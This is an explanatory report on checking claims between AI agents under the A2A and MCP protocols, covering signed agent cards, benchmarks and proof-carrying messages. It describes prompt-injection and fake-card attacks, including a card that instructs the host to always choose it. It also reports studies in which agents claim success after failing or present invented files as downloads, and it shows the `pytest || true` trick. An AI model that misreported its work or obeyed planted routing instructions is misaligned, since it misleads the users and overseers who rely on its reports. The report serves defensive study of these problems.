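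### What the protocols check

Suppose the buyer's agent wants to know whether a supplier's inspection record is genuine. It finds an agent that offers to check records, sends it the file and waits for an answer. A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* divides this exchange into four kinds of object:

- An agent card, which the hired agent publishes, gives its name, address, technical capabilities and skills.
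- A message consists of one or more parts. Each part holds text, a file, a link or structured data.
- A task has an identifier and a status, such as "working", "completed" or "failed".
- An artifact is the result of the task, made of the same kinds of parts as a message.

The answer that comes back might amount to this:

```
status:    completed
artifact:  record check
data:      batch 4471, genuine
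```

The A2A specification mostly sets rules for the form of messages, which software can enforce, and leaves the truth of the content to the sender. An agent hired to work on a file could therefore send an answer without opening the file, and the answer would still be valid A2A.

| Object | What the rules require | What the client takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Agent card | the required fields are present | the agent has the skills it lists |
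| Message part | it holds exactly one kind of content | the content is true |
| Task status | it is one of nine states, and a finished task accepts no more messages | the agent did the work |
| Artifact | it has an identifier and at least one part | the result came from the work the client asked for |

A client can catch some false entries on an agent's card by using the agent. If the card says the agent can stream live updates, the client can ask for a stream and see whether one arrives. The client can't check skills this way. Ghumare points out that a skill consists of names, tags and examples with no defined meaning, so matching a task to an agent is still a judgement, usually made by a language model.

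A2A messages lack the types that FIPA-ACL used to separate a promise from a statement of fact. The "role" field records only whether the client or the hired agent sent the message. A client that wants to hold an agent to a promise must work out from the content that the agent made one. It should also keep its own copy of the message, because the specification lets the hired agent decide which messages stay in the task's history.

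MCP has a similar division. Its current version came out in July 2026, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), each tool a server offers has a unique name and a description of its format. The server can also specify the format of the results, so a client can reject a price that arrives as a word instead of a number, but not a wrong price. Servers may add annotations about how a tool behaves. Clients are to treat these as untrusted unless they trust the server, according to the tools section of a draft of Model Context Protocol's specification from earlier in the year.

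In the notes to its sample code, the A2A Project tells developers to treat everything from an outside agent as untrusted input, including the agent's card, results and task statuses. But an agent cannot delegate work without acting on some of what other agents tell it, so developers still have to decide which claims to accept.

### What a signature on a card proves

The specification lets an agent's owner sign its card but doesn't require it. The owner's software puts the card into a standard form, with the fields in a fixed order, and then signs that form with a private key. The client rebuilds the same form and checks the signature with the matching public key. The check fails if anyone has changed any of the card's contents since it was signed. The specification recommends, but doesn't require, that clients verify a signature before they trust a card.

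A valid signature shows only that the card was signed with a particular key, not who owns that key. The signature can include the web address of the public key, and the client may fetch the key from there. An impostor could therefore write a card in a well-known laboratory's name, sign it with its own key and give that key's address, and the signature would be valid. To detect this, the client must already know which keys belong to the laboratory. Ghumare likewise says that signing protects the card's integrity, but that the client must decide separately whether to trust the organisation behind the key.

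Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* (2026) describes a stricter arrangement for agents that run on a company's own platform. The platform gives each running program a cryptographic identity, which the program uses to sign its card. Other software then checks that this program is allowed to serve this card. This stops an unauthorized program from posing as the payment processor. It doesn't help if someone altered the card before the legitimate program started, because the program would sign the altered version.

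Red Hat compares an agent card to a business card on which anyone can print "doctor". Even the strictest signing shows the client only who issued the card, not whether its claims are true. If a laboratory signs a card that lists "detects forged records" for an agent that has never been tested on a forgery, every signature check will pass. Knowing the issuer's identity still has some value, because a client that discovers the false claim knows whose reputation score to lower.

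### Overstated skills

An agent paid per task has a reason to list skills on its agent card that it doesn't have. Ghumare tells developers that the examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when choosing where to send work. If nobody checks the cards, a client learns little from them.

LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* shows how an exaggerated card can attract a task meant for another agent. In the demonstration, a security consultant set up a host agent that chose among four others by reading their cards. One card listed currency conversion, and another described its agent as good at everything. When the consultant asked for the value of a pound in dollars, the host picked the second agent. In a real system, that agent would have seen the user's data and could have returned a false exchange rate.

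However, the winning card also contained an instruction always to choose it, and the host cited this instruction as well as the agent's supposed versatility. The host even called the currency converter the most appropriate choice in its reasoning. The demonstration therefore doesn't show that the false claim would have worked without the instruction. It also consisted of a single question to dummy agents on one machine. A proper test would remove the instruction, shuffle the order of the cards and repeat the question many times.

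Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) comes closer to separating the two. It is a simulated market in which customers' agents search for businesses, exchange messages with the businesses' agents and pay for what they choose. In some runs, a business made false claims about its credentials or popularity, and in others it tried to plant instructions in the customer's agent. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted all of these attempts, while GPT-4o was very vulnerable to planted instructions. Two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20b and Qwen3-4b, also paid more to businesses that made false claims without planting instructions. How much a false claim earns a seller therefore depends on the buyer's model, which the seller may not know in advance.

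### A2ASecBench

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) ran six kinds of attack on A2A's official sample software. In this set-up, a host agent passes the user's requests to three remote agents, all running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers adapted the set-up to travel, healthcare and finance by changing the agents' instructions, tools and cards, and had a language model generate test cases for each domain. The table gives the share of trials in which the attack succeeded.

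| Class | Attack | Travel | Healthcare | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Fake copies of a card | 82.0% | 81.6% | 82.8% |
| Supply chain | Capabilities missing from a card | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Protocol logic | Four attacks, each | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The four attacks on protocol logic stall tasks, flood the system with unfinished tasks, or smuggle harmful links or code through it. Only the first two rows concern false or incomplete claims.

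In the test with fake copies, a model had to pick the genuine card from a set that included ten altered versions, and the attack succeeded if the model chose wrong. The five models tested picked the genuine card in about 18% of trials on average, compared with 9% for random guessing. The attack's 82% success rate is therefore a weak measure of how easily models fall for a fake, because it depends heavily on the number of fakes. Random guessing would fail 91% of the time with ten fakes, but only 50% of the time with one.

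A more capable model might not do much better, because the altered cards followed all the formatting rules and differed only slightly from the original. Without a known key or address for comparison, a model may find nothing in the text that identifies the genuine card.

In the second attack, an agent deceived the system by omission, listing only harmless functions on its card and leaving out others it had. The attack counted as a success if the rest of the system didn't notice, and it never noticed. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance. Neither attack tests an agent that claims a skill it lacks, so the benchmark doesn't measure how often agents get work by overstating their skills.

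Li and colleagues conclude that current A2A deployments lack robust safeguards. That goes further than their evidence, since they tested sample code that the A2A Project publishes for demonstration only. A rate of 100% shows that the samples contain no check for undeclared functions. A company that added such a check before going live might get a very different result. The weakness also appears in ANP, a rival protocol, where fake cards succeeded in 98% of trials and undeclared capabilities in all of them.

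The four attacks on protocol logic still succeeded between 23% and 94% of the time against NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, a widely used filter. The filter was not tested against the two attacks on cards. A filter that reads messages one at a time would probably have trouble detecting these, because an honest card and a false one can contain the same words.

### False reports of finished work

A client that has chosen a competent agent must still rely on the agent's reports. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested how 11 language models report to a user when something prevents them from completing a task. They define upward deception as a final report that looks like a success when the full record of the agent's actions shows a failure. The user sees only the report. An A2A client is in the same position because A2A deliberately keeps the hired agent's tools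 and plans private.

The researchers gave each model 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, each with a built-in obstacle. Nobody asked the agents to lie or gave them a reason to.

| Obstacle | What counted as a false report | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| The file won't open | answering without saying so | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the answer | answering without saying so | 76.4% | 55–90% |
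| The file won't open, but a similar one will | using the other file without saying so | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | not reporting the failed download | 72.0% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | not reporting that it is missing | 58.4% | 0–82.5% |

The published average for the last row is 60.7%, but the rates for the individual models average 58.4%.

Some agents wrote the missing file themselves and presented it as the download. They did this in 22% of the tasks without a download tool and 45% of those with a nonexistent file. These figures exclude cases where the agent hinted anywhere, even inside the file, that the content was made up. GPT-5 never presented an invented file as real when the requested one did not exist, perhaps because OpenAI had trained it specifically against deception. But when a file was unreadable, GPT-5 failed to say so 62.5% of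 the time.

In some cases the agents' logs rule out an honest mistake. One agent searched for the dose of a drug, recorded that it had found none, and reported a specific dose anyway. The answer may have been bullshit in Frankfurt's sense, given because the agent had to say something, rather than an attempt to make the user believe something false.

Two further experiments support that reading. Many of the tasks required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. When the researchers dropped this requirement for three of the models, false reports fell sharply. They also fell when the researchers instructed the agents not to guess and to report any problem.

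| Model | With fixed format | Without it | Ordinary instructions | Told to report problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | 87.5% | 47.5% | 63.8% | 25.0% |
| Kimi K2 | 95.0% | 72.5% | 83.3% | 50.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 87.5% | 52.5% | 77.5% | 30.0% |

The extra instructions cut false reports by 33 to 48 percentage points, a large effect for a few added sentences. Guo and colleagues call the benefit limited, which is true in the sense that matters to a client, who would still get a false report in a quarter to a half of the cases where something went wrong.

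The format's effect matters for structured messages in general. A form that accepts only "genuine" or "forged" gives an agent no way to report that it could not open the file. A2A's task status lets an agent report "failed" or ask for more input, but the study did not test whether agents would use such an option. A designer could add "could not check" to a result form and measure the difference.

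These rates apply only to tasks that cannot be done as asked, so they don't estimate how often an agent's reports are false overall. GPT-5 also judged all the answers, including its own, and developers have since replaced most of the models. The method will still be useful after the figures are out of date. For example, before relying on an agent that checks records, a buyer could send it a few files known to be unreadable and count how many the agent labels "genuine".

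### Demonstrations and observed harm

All of this evidence comes from demonstrations, simulations and controlled tests, and none of it records a false claim that cost a real customer money or misled one in a live system. Ghumare's guide describes two "field cases" taken from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In one, a card imitates a trusted card but changes the address. In the other, a card carries instructions aimed at the client's model. The guide gives no victim, date or loss for either case, so they are better read as types of attack than as incidents.

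Public A2A agents may still be too rare for many incidents to have happened. Lane (2026), in *Most Published Agent Cards Are Not Actually A2A*, looked for agent cards at the web addresses of companies in a large catalogue of software services. 20,185 addresses answered, but only 65 providers served a card, and 15 of those had put it at an old location where current clients don't look. Companies may run many more agents inside their own networks, which such a survey would miss. MCP is far more common. Anthropic reports more than 400 million downloads a month of MCP software kits.

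Harm may also go unnoticed. A user who receives a fabricated file with the right name, from an agent that reports "completed", has no reason to complain. To find such cases, investigators would have to redo a sample of finished tasks and compare the results, or get the hired agent's logs, which A2A does not require its owner to share.

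## Messages that carry evidence for their claims

A client could check a hired agent's report if it came with another program's records of what the agent did. Ghosh (2026) proposed a protocol for this, called Proof-Carrying Messages (PCM). It relies on attestations, which are signed records, made by a party other than the agent, of events the agent claims happened.

### A refund request

In Ghosh's main example, agent A asks agent B to refund $120 on order 81. A claims that Alice approved refunds of up to $200 on this order, that the refund software passed its tests, and that A fetched the order from a particular website. A's signature would show only that the message came from A. The claims could still be false, because A may have mistaken a failed test for a pass, or a malicious web page may have taken control of A.

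PCM adds a separate program, the signer, which holds all the signing keys and which A cannot control. The exchange has five steps:

1. Before A uses a tool, it asks the signer, which can allow the call, refuse it or ask a person. The signer records the decision and the person's answer.
2. For calls that matter, another program, the executor, runs the tool in A's place and reports the result to the signer.
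3. The signer adds each record to an append-only log, which A cannot write to.
4. A writes its message and attaches the records that support each claim. The signer checks that the message names A as the sender, then signs all of it.
5. B checks the signature and the records without contacting A or the signer, and marks each claim proven, unproven or failed.

B can confirm that a record is in the log without seeing the whole log. The signer computes a hash of each record, a short string that changes if the record does. It hashes these strings in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one string is left, and signs that string. A attaches the few hashes that B needs to recompute the final string from the record. For a log of n records, B needs at most log₂ n hashes, rounded up, which is 4 for the nine records in Ghosh's worked example and 20 for a million.

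A claim is unproven if it has no evidence or the evidence does not settle it. It fails if it is badly formed, if the evidence does not check out, or if none of the attached records supports it. B rejects a message with any failed claim. If nothing failed but something is unproven, B should treat that part as A's word. Ghosh's demonstration gives these results:

| A's message | B's verdict |
|---|---|
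| $120 refund, with the records of Alice's approval | accept |
| The same, plus "the tests passed" with no evidence | accept, with the test claim unproven |
| The approval, with one record's hash altered | reject |
| $500 refund, with the records of Alice's approval | reject |

### Why an agent's own report is not proof

Suppose A runs the tests itself and tells the signer that they passed. The signer's record of this is genuine and unaltered, but it proves only that A said so. PCM therefore never marks a claim as proven based on such a record. The signer labels each result as either the agent's report or the executor's, so A can't pass off its own report as the executor's by writing "executor" in it.

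*Epistemic Guard* (2026) applies the same separation to an agent's ordinary prose. Software running outside the agent's process signs a record of every tool call. If the agent writes that it has changed something, the software looks for a matching record before the reply reaches the user.

An outsider's record can also be genuine but fail to support the claim. Agents choose the names of their own tool calls, so A could name a call "refund-81-approved" when it only reads a file. If Alice approved reading the file, A could cite her approval as if it covered the refund. An early draft of PCM accepted this. The current version requires three linked records: the signer's decision about the call, its question to Alice and her answer. B can also require proof that the approval covers the present request, so that Alice's approval of a $5 refund does not support a $50 refund.

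Test results raise a similar problem. The command `pytest || true` reports success even when the tests fail, so PCM accepts only a single plain test command as evidence for a claim. Some plain commands still succeed without running any tests, because they include an option that selects none. "Proven" therefore means only that the command ran and reported success, and B still has to decide whether it was an adequate test.

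### Authority that can only narrow

Alice gives her approval by agreeing to the exact terms of a grant, which the signer then issues. This one lets A request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for one hour. If she also allows A to delegate, A can ask the signer for a smaller grant for agent C, say up to $150 on the same order for the next half hour. The signer refuses any new grant that would allow something the old one didn't, so it would reject one for $250 even if it lasted only ten minutes.

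If S₀ is the set of requests that Alice's grant allows and S₁, S₂ and so on are the sets that later grants allow, then

S₀ ⊇ S₁ ⊇ S₂ ⊇ …

B rechecks the whole chain and confirms that every grant in it covers the request. The comparison is deliberately crude so that all receivers reach the same answer. For example, a new grant for orders "at least 81 and at most 81" would fail, although it means the same as "order 81".

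The limits apply to each request separately. A could send two different requests for $120 within the hour, and both would satisfy a $200 grant, so B has to keep its own record of what it has refunded. In the current version, Alice also cannot revoke a grant. The signer limits the risk by issuing grants that last at most 24 hours.

### The benchmark

Ghosh tested PCM on 926 messages built from real test runs, web requests, file writes and approvals. Ghosh calls the 712 false messages lies, although a program generated them and no agent decided to deceive anyone. They fall into 16 classes. Some cite an approval that never happened, report a failed test as a pass, use records from another agent's session, replay an old message or widen a grant. The other 214 messages were true, though some lacked adequate evidence.

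The table compares PCM with plain A2A and with models of six deployed protocols.

| Protocol | What the receiver can check | Lies accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Plain A2A | nothing | 712 (100%) |
| A2A with signed agent cards | who issued the sender's card | 712 (100%) |
| uAgents | the sender's signature and the intended receiver | 702 (98.6%) |
| RFC 9421 | the sender's signature, with a check for repeated messages | 682 (95.8%) |
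| SCITT | whether the attached records are in a trusted log | 550 (77.2%) |
| Verifiable Intent | signed permission for a purchase | 509 (71.5%) |
| AP2 | signed permission for a purchase | 504 (70.8%) |
| PCM | each claim against an outsider's records | 10 (1.4%) |

In most of these protocols, a lying sender signs its own false claim. SCITT can detect forged records but has no rule for deciding whether a genuine record supports the claim. A receiver that combined the checks of AP2, SCITT and RFC 9421 would still accept 365 lies.

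PCM rejected 626 lies and accepted another 76 with the false claim marked unproven. A receiver that ignored this warning would be misled by 86 lies in total, or 12%, including 10 that PCM accepted without the warning. Of 83 honest messages, PCM fully accepted 69, accepted 12 with a warning and rejected 2. In both rejected cases, the agent had reached a website that returned a "not found" error, but the log recorded only that the request had failed.

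Ghosh designed the protocol, chose the classes of lie, built the benchmark and wrote the models of the rival protocols from their specifications, without running their software. The lies concern tests, websites, files, approvals and grants, which are the things PCM can check. AP2 was built to authorise purchases, so it could not have caught any of the 450 lies about tests, websites and files. Ghosh reports that AP2 rejected 63 of the lies only because the data lacked details its model needed. Counting these as accepted would raise the number of lies AP2 accepted to 567.

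The final figure also comes from a repaired version of PCM. In the first run, PCM accepted 23 of 687 lies. Six used an approval for a smaller or different request. Another seven used the address 0127.0.0.1, which PCM and the test computer read as two different addresses, so PCM wrongly confirmed that the agent had contacted a computer it had never reached. Ghosh fixed both problems, added 47 messages and ran the benchmark again. The benchmark was useful for exposing these faults, but other researchers would need to try new lies to find out how many remain.

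### Records of something that is no longer true

All 10 lies that PCM accepted in the final run cited genuine records that were out of date. In five, a test suite passed, somebody changed the code, the suite failed, and the sender cited the earlier pass. In the other five, the sender wrote a file twice and cited the first version. PCM accepted these lies because it checks that an event happened but not whether its result still holds.

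PCM caught none of the 10 lies of this type, so the 1.4% figure depends on how many of them Ghosh included. If half the lies in a market were out-of-date records, PCM as tested would accept about half of all the lies.

A receiver can reduce the risk by refusing records older than, for example, five minutes, or older than the last change it knows about. If it has the file, it can check the claim conclusively by comparing the file's hash with the one in the claim. Ghosh also plans a version in which the message includes every record from the cited call up to the moment of signing. This would reveal a later failure in the same session, but not one in another session. Each additional record would add about 1 kilobyte to the message.

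### Omissions and dishonest signers

PCM cannot prove that something did not happen, because the sender chooses which records to attach. Zhao (2026) proves the general result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*. Suppose a firm claims that a person approved every attachment its agent emailed in March, and the agent's log lists three emails, all approved. The agent may have sent only those three, or it may have also sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log is identical in both cases, so nobody can confirm the claim from the log alone.

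Signing the log does not help, because a signature protects only the entries in it. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in an agent's activity. A tamper-evident log kept by the agent's own software exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28. In the email example, a mail gateway that every message must pass through could supply the outside record. Disproving the firm's claim is easier, because it takes only one email with no matching entry in a complete record of approvals.

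A checker with every record from a session can catch some false claims that something is absent. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes a system in which the software that runs an agent's tools keeps a signed receipt for each call. If the agent says it found no emails but the receipt lists three, the software flags the contradiction. It caught 91.3% of false claims of absence in a benchmark of artificially inserted errors. However, anyone with the key needed to check the receipts can also forge them, so the method suits a user checking their own agent better than a buyer checking a supplier's.

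PCM's guarantees also depend on an honest signer. Anyone who obtained the signer's key could invent approvals, grants and log entries. In a market, a supplier that ran its own signer could forge evidence for its own agent. PCM would then protect a buyer against a supplier's agent that malfunctioned or fell under an attacker's control, but not against a dishonest supplier. To protect buyers from dishonest suppliers, the market operator or another party that the buyer trusts would have to run the signer and the executor.

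Even an honest attestation supports only a narrow claim. According to *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (2026), a sender's signature is evidence that the sender wrote a message, but not that anyone received it. A signed receipt shows that someone claims to have received the message, not that it was delivered or that anyone then did the work.

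### A different check for each kind of claim

PCM covers only four kinds of claim: that tests passed, that a person approved something, that an agent reached a website and that it wrote a file. Kadaboina (2026), in *Pramāṇa*, offers a broader scheme that takes its name from the classical Indian term for a means of valid knowledge. Each claim states what it rests on, which determines how a receiver checks it. A supplier's claims might look like this:

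| Type | Supplier's claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | "hardness: 62" | fetch the source record and compare the value |
| Citation | a line quoted from a safety standard | fetch the standard and look for the line |
| Inference | "high quality" under a named grading rule | apply the rule again to the stated facts |
| Analogy | "92% similar to batch 4102" | calculate the similarity again |

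The check returns "verified", "rejected" or "unverifiable". Checking a measurement or citation against the same source always gives the same result. Checking an inference or analogy does too if the receiver uses a fixed procedure, but a language model might give a different result the next time. The analogy check also has a loophole. If the supplier writes "similar to batch 4102" without a similarity score, the claim passes as long as the receiver can calculate one, even if it is low.

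Pramāṇa compares a claim with its source, whereas PCM also requires that someone other than the agent wrote the record. If the supplier invents an inspection record and publishes it on its own website, a measurement that matches the record will pass Pramāṇa's check. Kadaboina acknowledges this and leaves it to other systems to verify that sources are authentic.

Kadaboina used a computer search to confirm that claims move through the protocol correctly, for example that nobody sees a claim before someone has verified it. The search did not measure how many false claims the checks would catch. A small experiment in the same paper tested an alternative, panels of language models reviewing code, and Kadaboina states that the experiment does not validate Pramāṇa.

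### Labels without verification

*Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Cao and Dou, November 2026) describes a framework that aims to stop an unsupported claim from changing or losing its warning as agents repeat it. The framework labels each claim with its source, any evidence, whether that evidence supports it, and which agents have passed it on, but does not check whether the claim is true.

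In the experiment, a claim passed through five agents, each of which wrote a summary for the next. The claims came from a fact-checking data set, and the available evidence neither supported nor contradicted them. Some chains used one small open-weight model throughout, while others used five different models in a fixed order. Agents received either plain text or the claim with its label, which they had to return in a structured form. The table shows the results after the fifth agent.

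| | Plain text | With labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning as the original, one model | 62.7% | 97.0% |
| Same meaning as the original, five models | 31.3% | 95.7% |
| Unsupported details, one model | 31.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsupported details, five models | 59.0% | 2.9% |

The improvement is large, but the labels may not account for all of it. The structured form had a separate field for the claim, so agents could have copied the claim without paying attention to its label. Testing the form without information about support would separate the two explanations. The text-only agents also had to write a "verified" summary with nothing to verify it against, which may have encouraged them to add details.

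The models did not always preserve labels. In the mixed chain, the fourth model, Mistral, kept the complete label in only 64.6% of its outputs. The fifth model kept 99.9% of the labels it received, but this figure doesn't measure how many labels stayed intact through the whole chain.

If a false claim enters this system, the labels help it reach the last agent unchanged. The labels can still be useful if the claim is honestly labeled "unsupported" and the last agent takes notice. But a dishonest supplier could label it "supported", and nothing in the framework would show that the label is false.

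An experiment in *The Civilization Framework* suggests that models adopt far fewer false claims when they can verify them. One language model adopted an incorrect claim it received in 54.2% of cases when it could not verify the claim before answering, and in 4.2% when it had full ability to verify it. Labelling where the claim came from helped under only one of two planned analyses. The paper reports all these results as exploratory because a check on the model's use of tools failed.

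### Which kinds of deception evidence can expose

Attached evidence works best against the ways of misleading that leave a contradiction between the message and somebody else's record.

| Way to mislead | Can attached evidence expose it? |
|---|---|
| A false component | yes, if an outsider observed the fact |
| A missing component | only if the receiver requires that component |
| True components arranged to mislead | rarely, because each one can pass |
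| A promise the sender does not mean to keep | no |
| A false source or false evidence | yes, unless the party that vouched for it was wrong or dishonest |
| Alteration by an intermediary | yes, if the receiver gets the original signed message |

In the supplier's offer, "quality: high" needs an attestation from whoever inspected the goods, and PCM has no claim type for this. PCM could show that the supplier's agent contacted the warehouse database before writing "in stock: yes". That would rule out an agent that never checked the database, but PCM's record would not show what the database returned.

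PCM lets a receiver list the types of claim that a request must include, so a buyer could refuse to rely on an offer that lacks them. The list would not help with a fact the buyer had not thought to ask about. In the padded-box example, the supplier could attach genuine records of the new packaging and the fall in breakages without mentioning that it had stopped selling glassware. Marking both reports "proven" might even make the buyer more confident in the false conclusion.

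A broker that summarises a signed offer in its own words is writing a new message, so the buyer has to ask for the original. Some systems also pass internal model state between agents, which receivers cannot easily inspect.

Evidence can make a promise more believable without showing that the sender means it. A supplier that promises delivery on Friday could attach a haulier's signed record of the lorry booking. It could cancel the booking an hour later, and the record would still be genuine.
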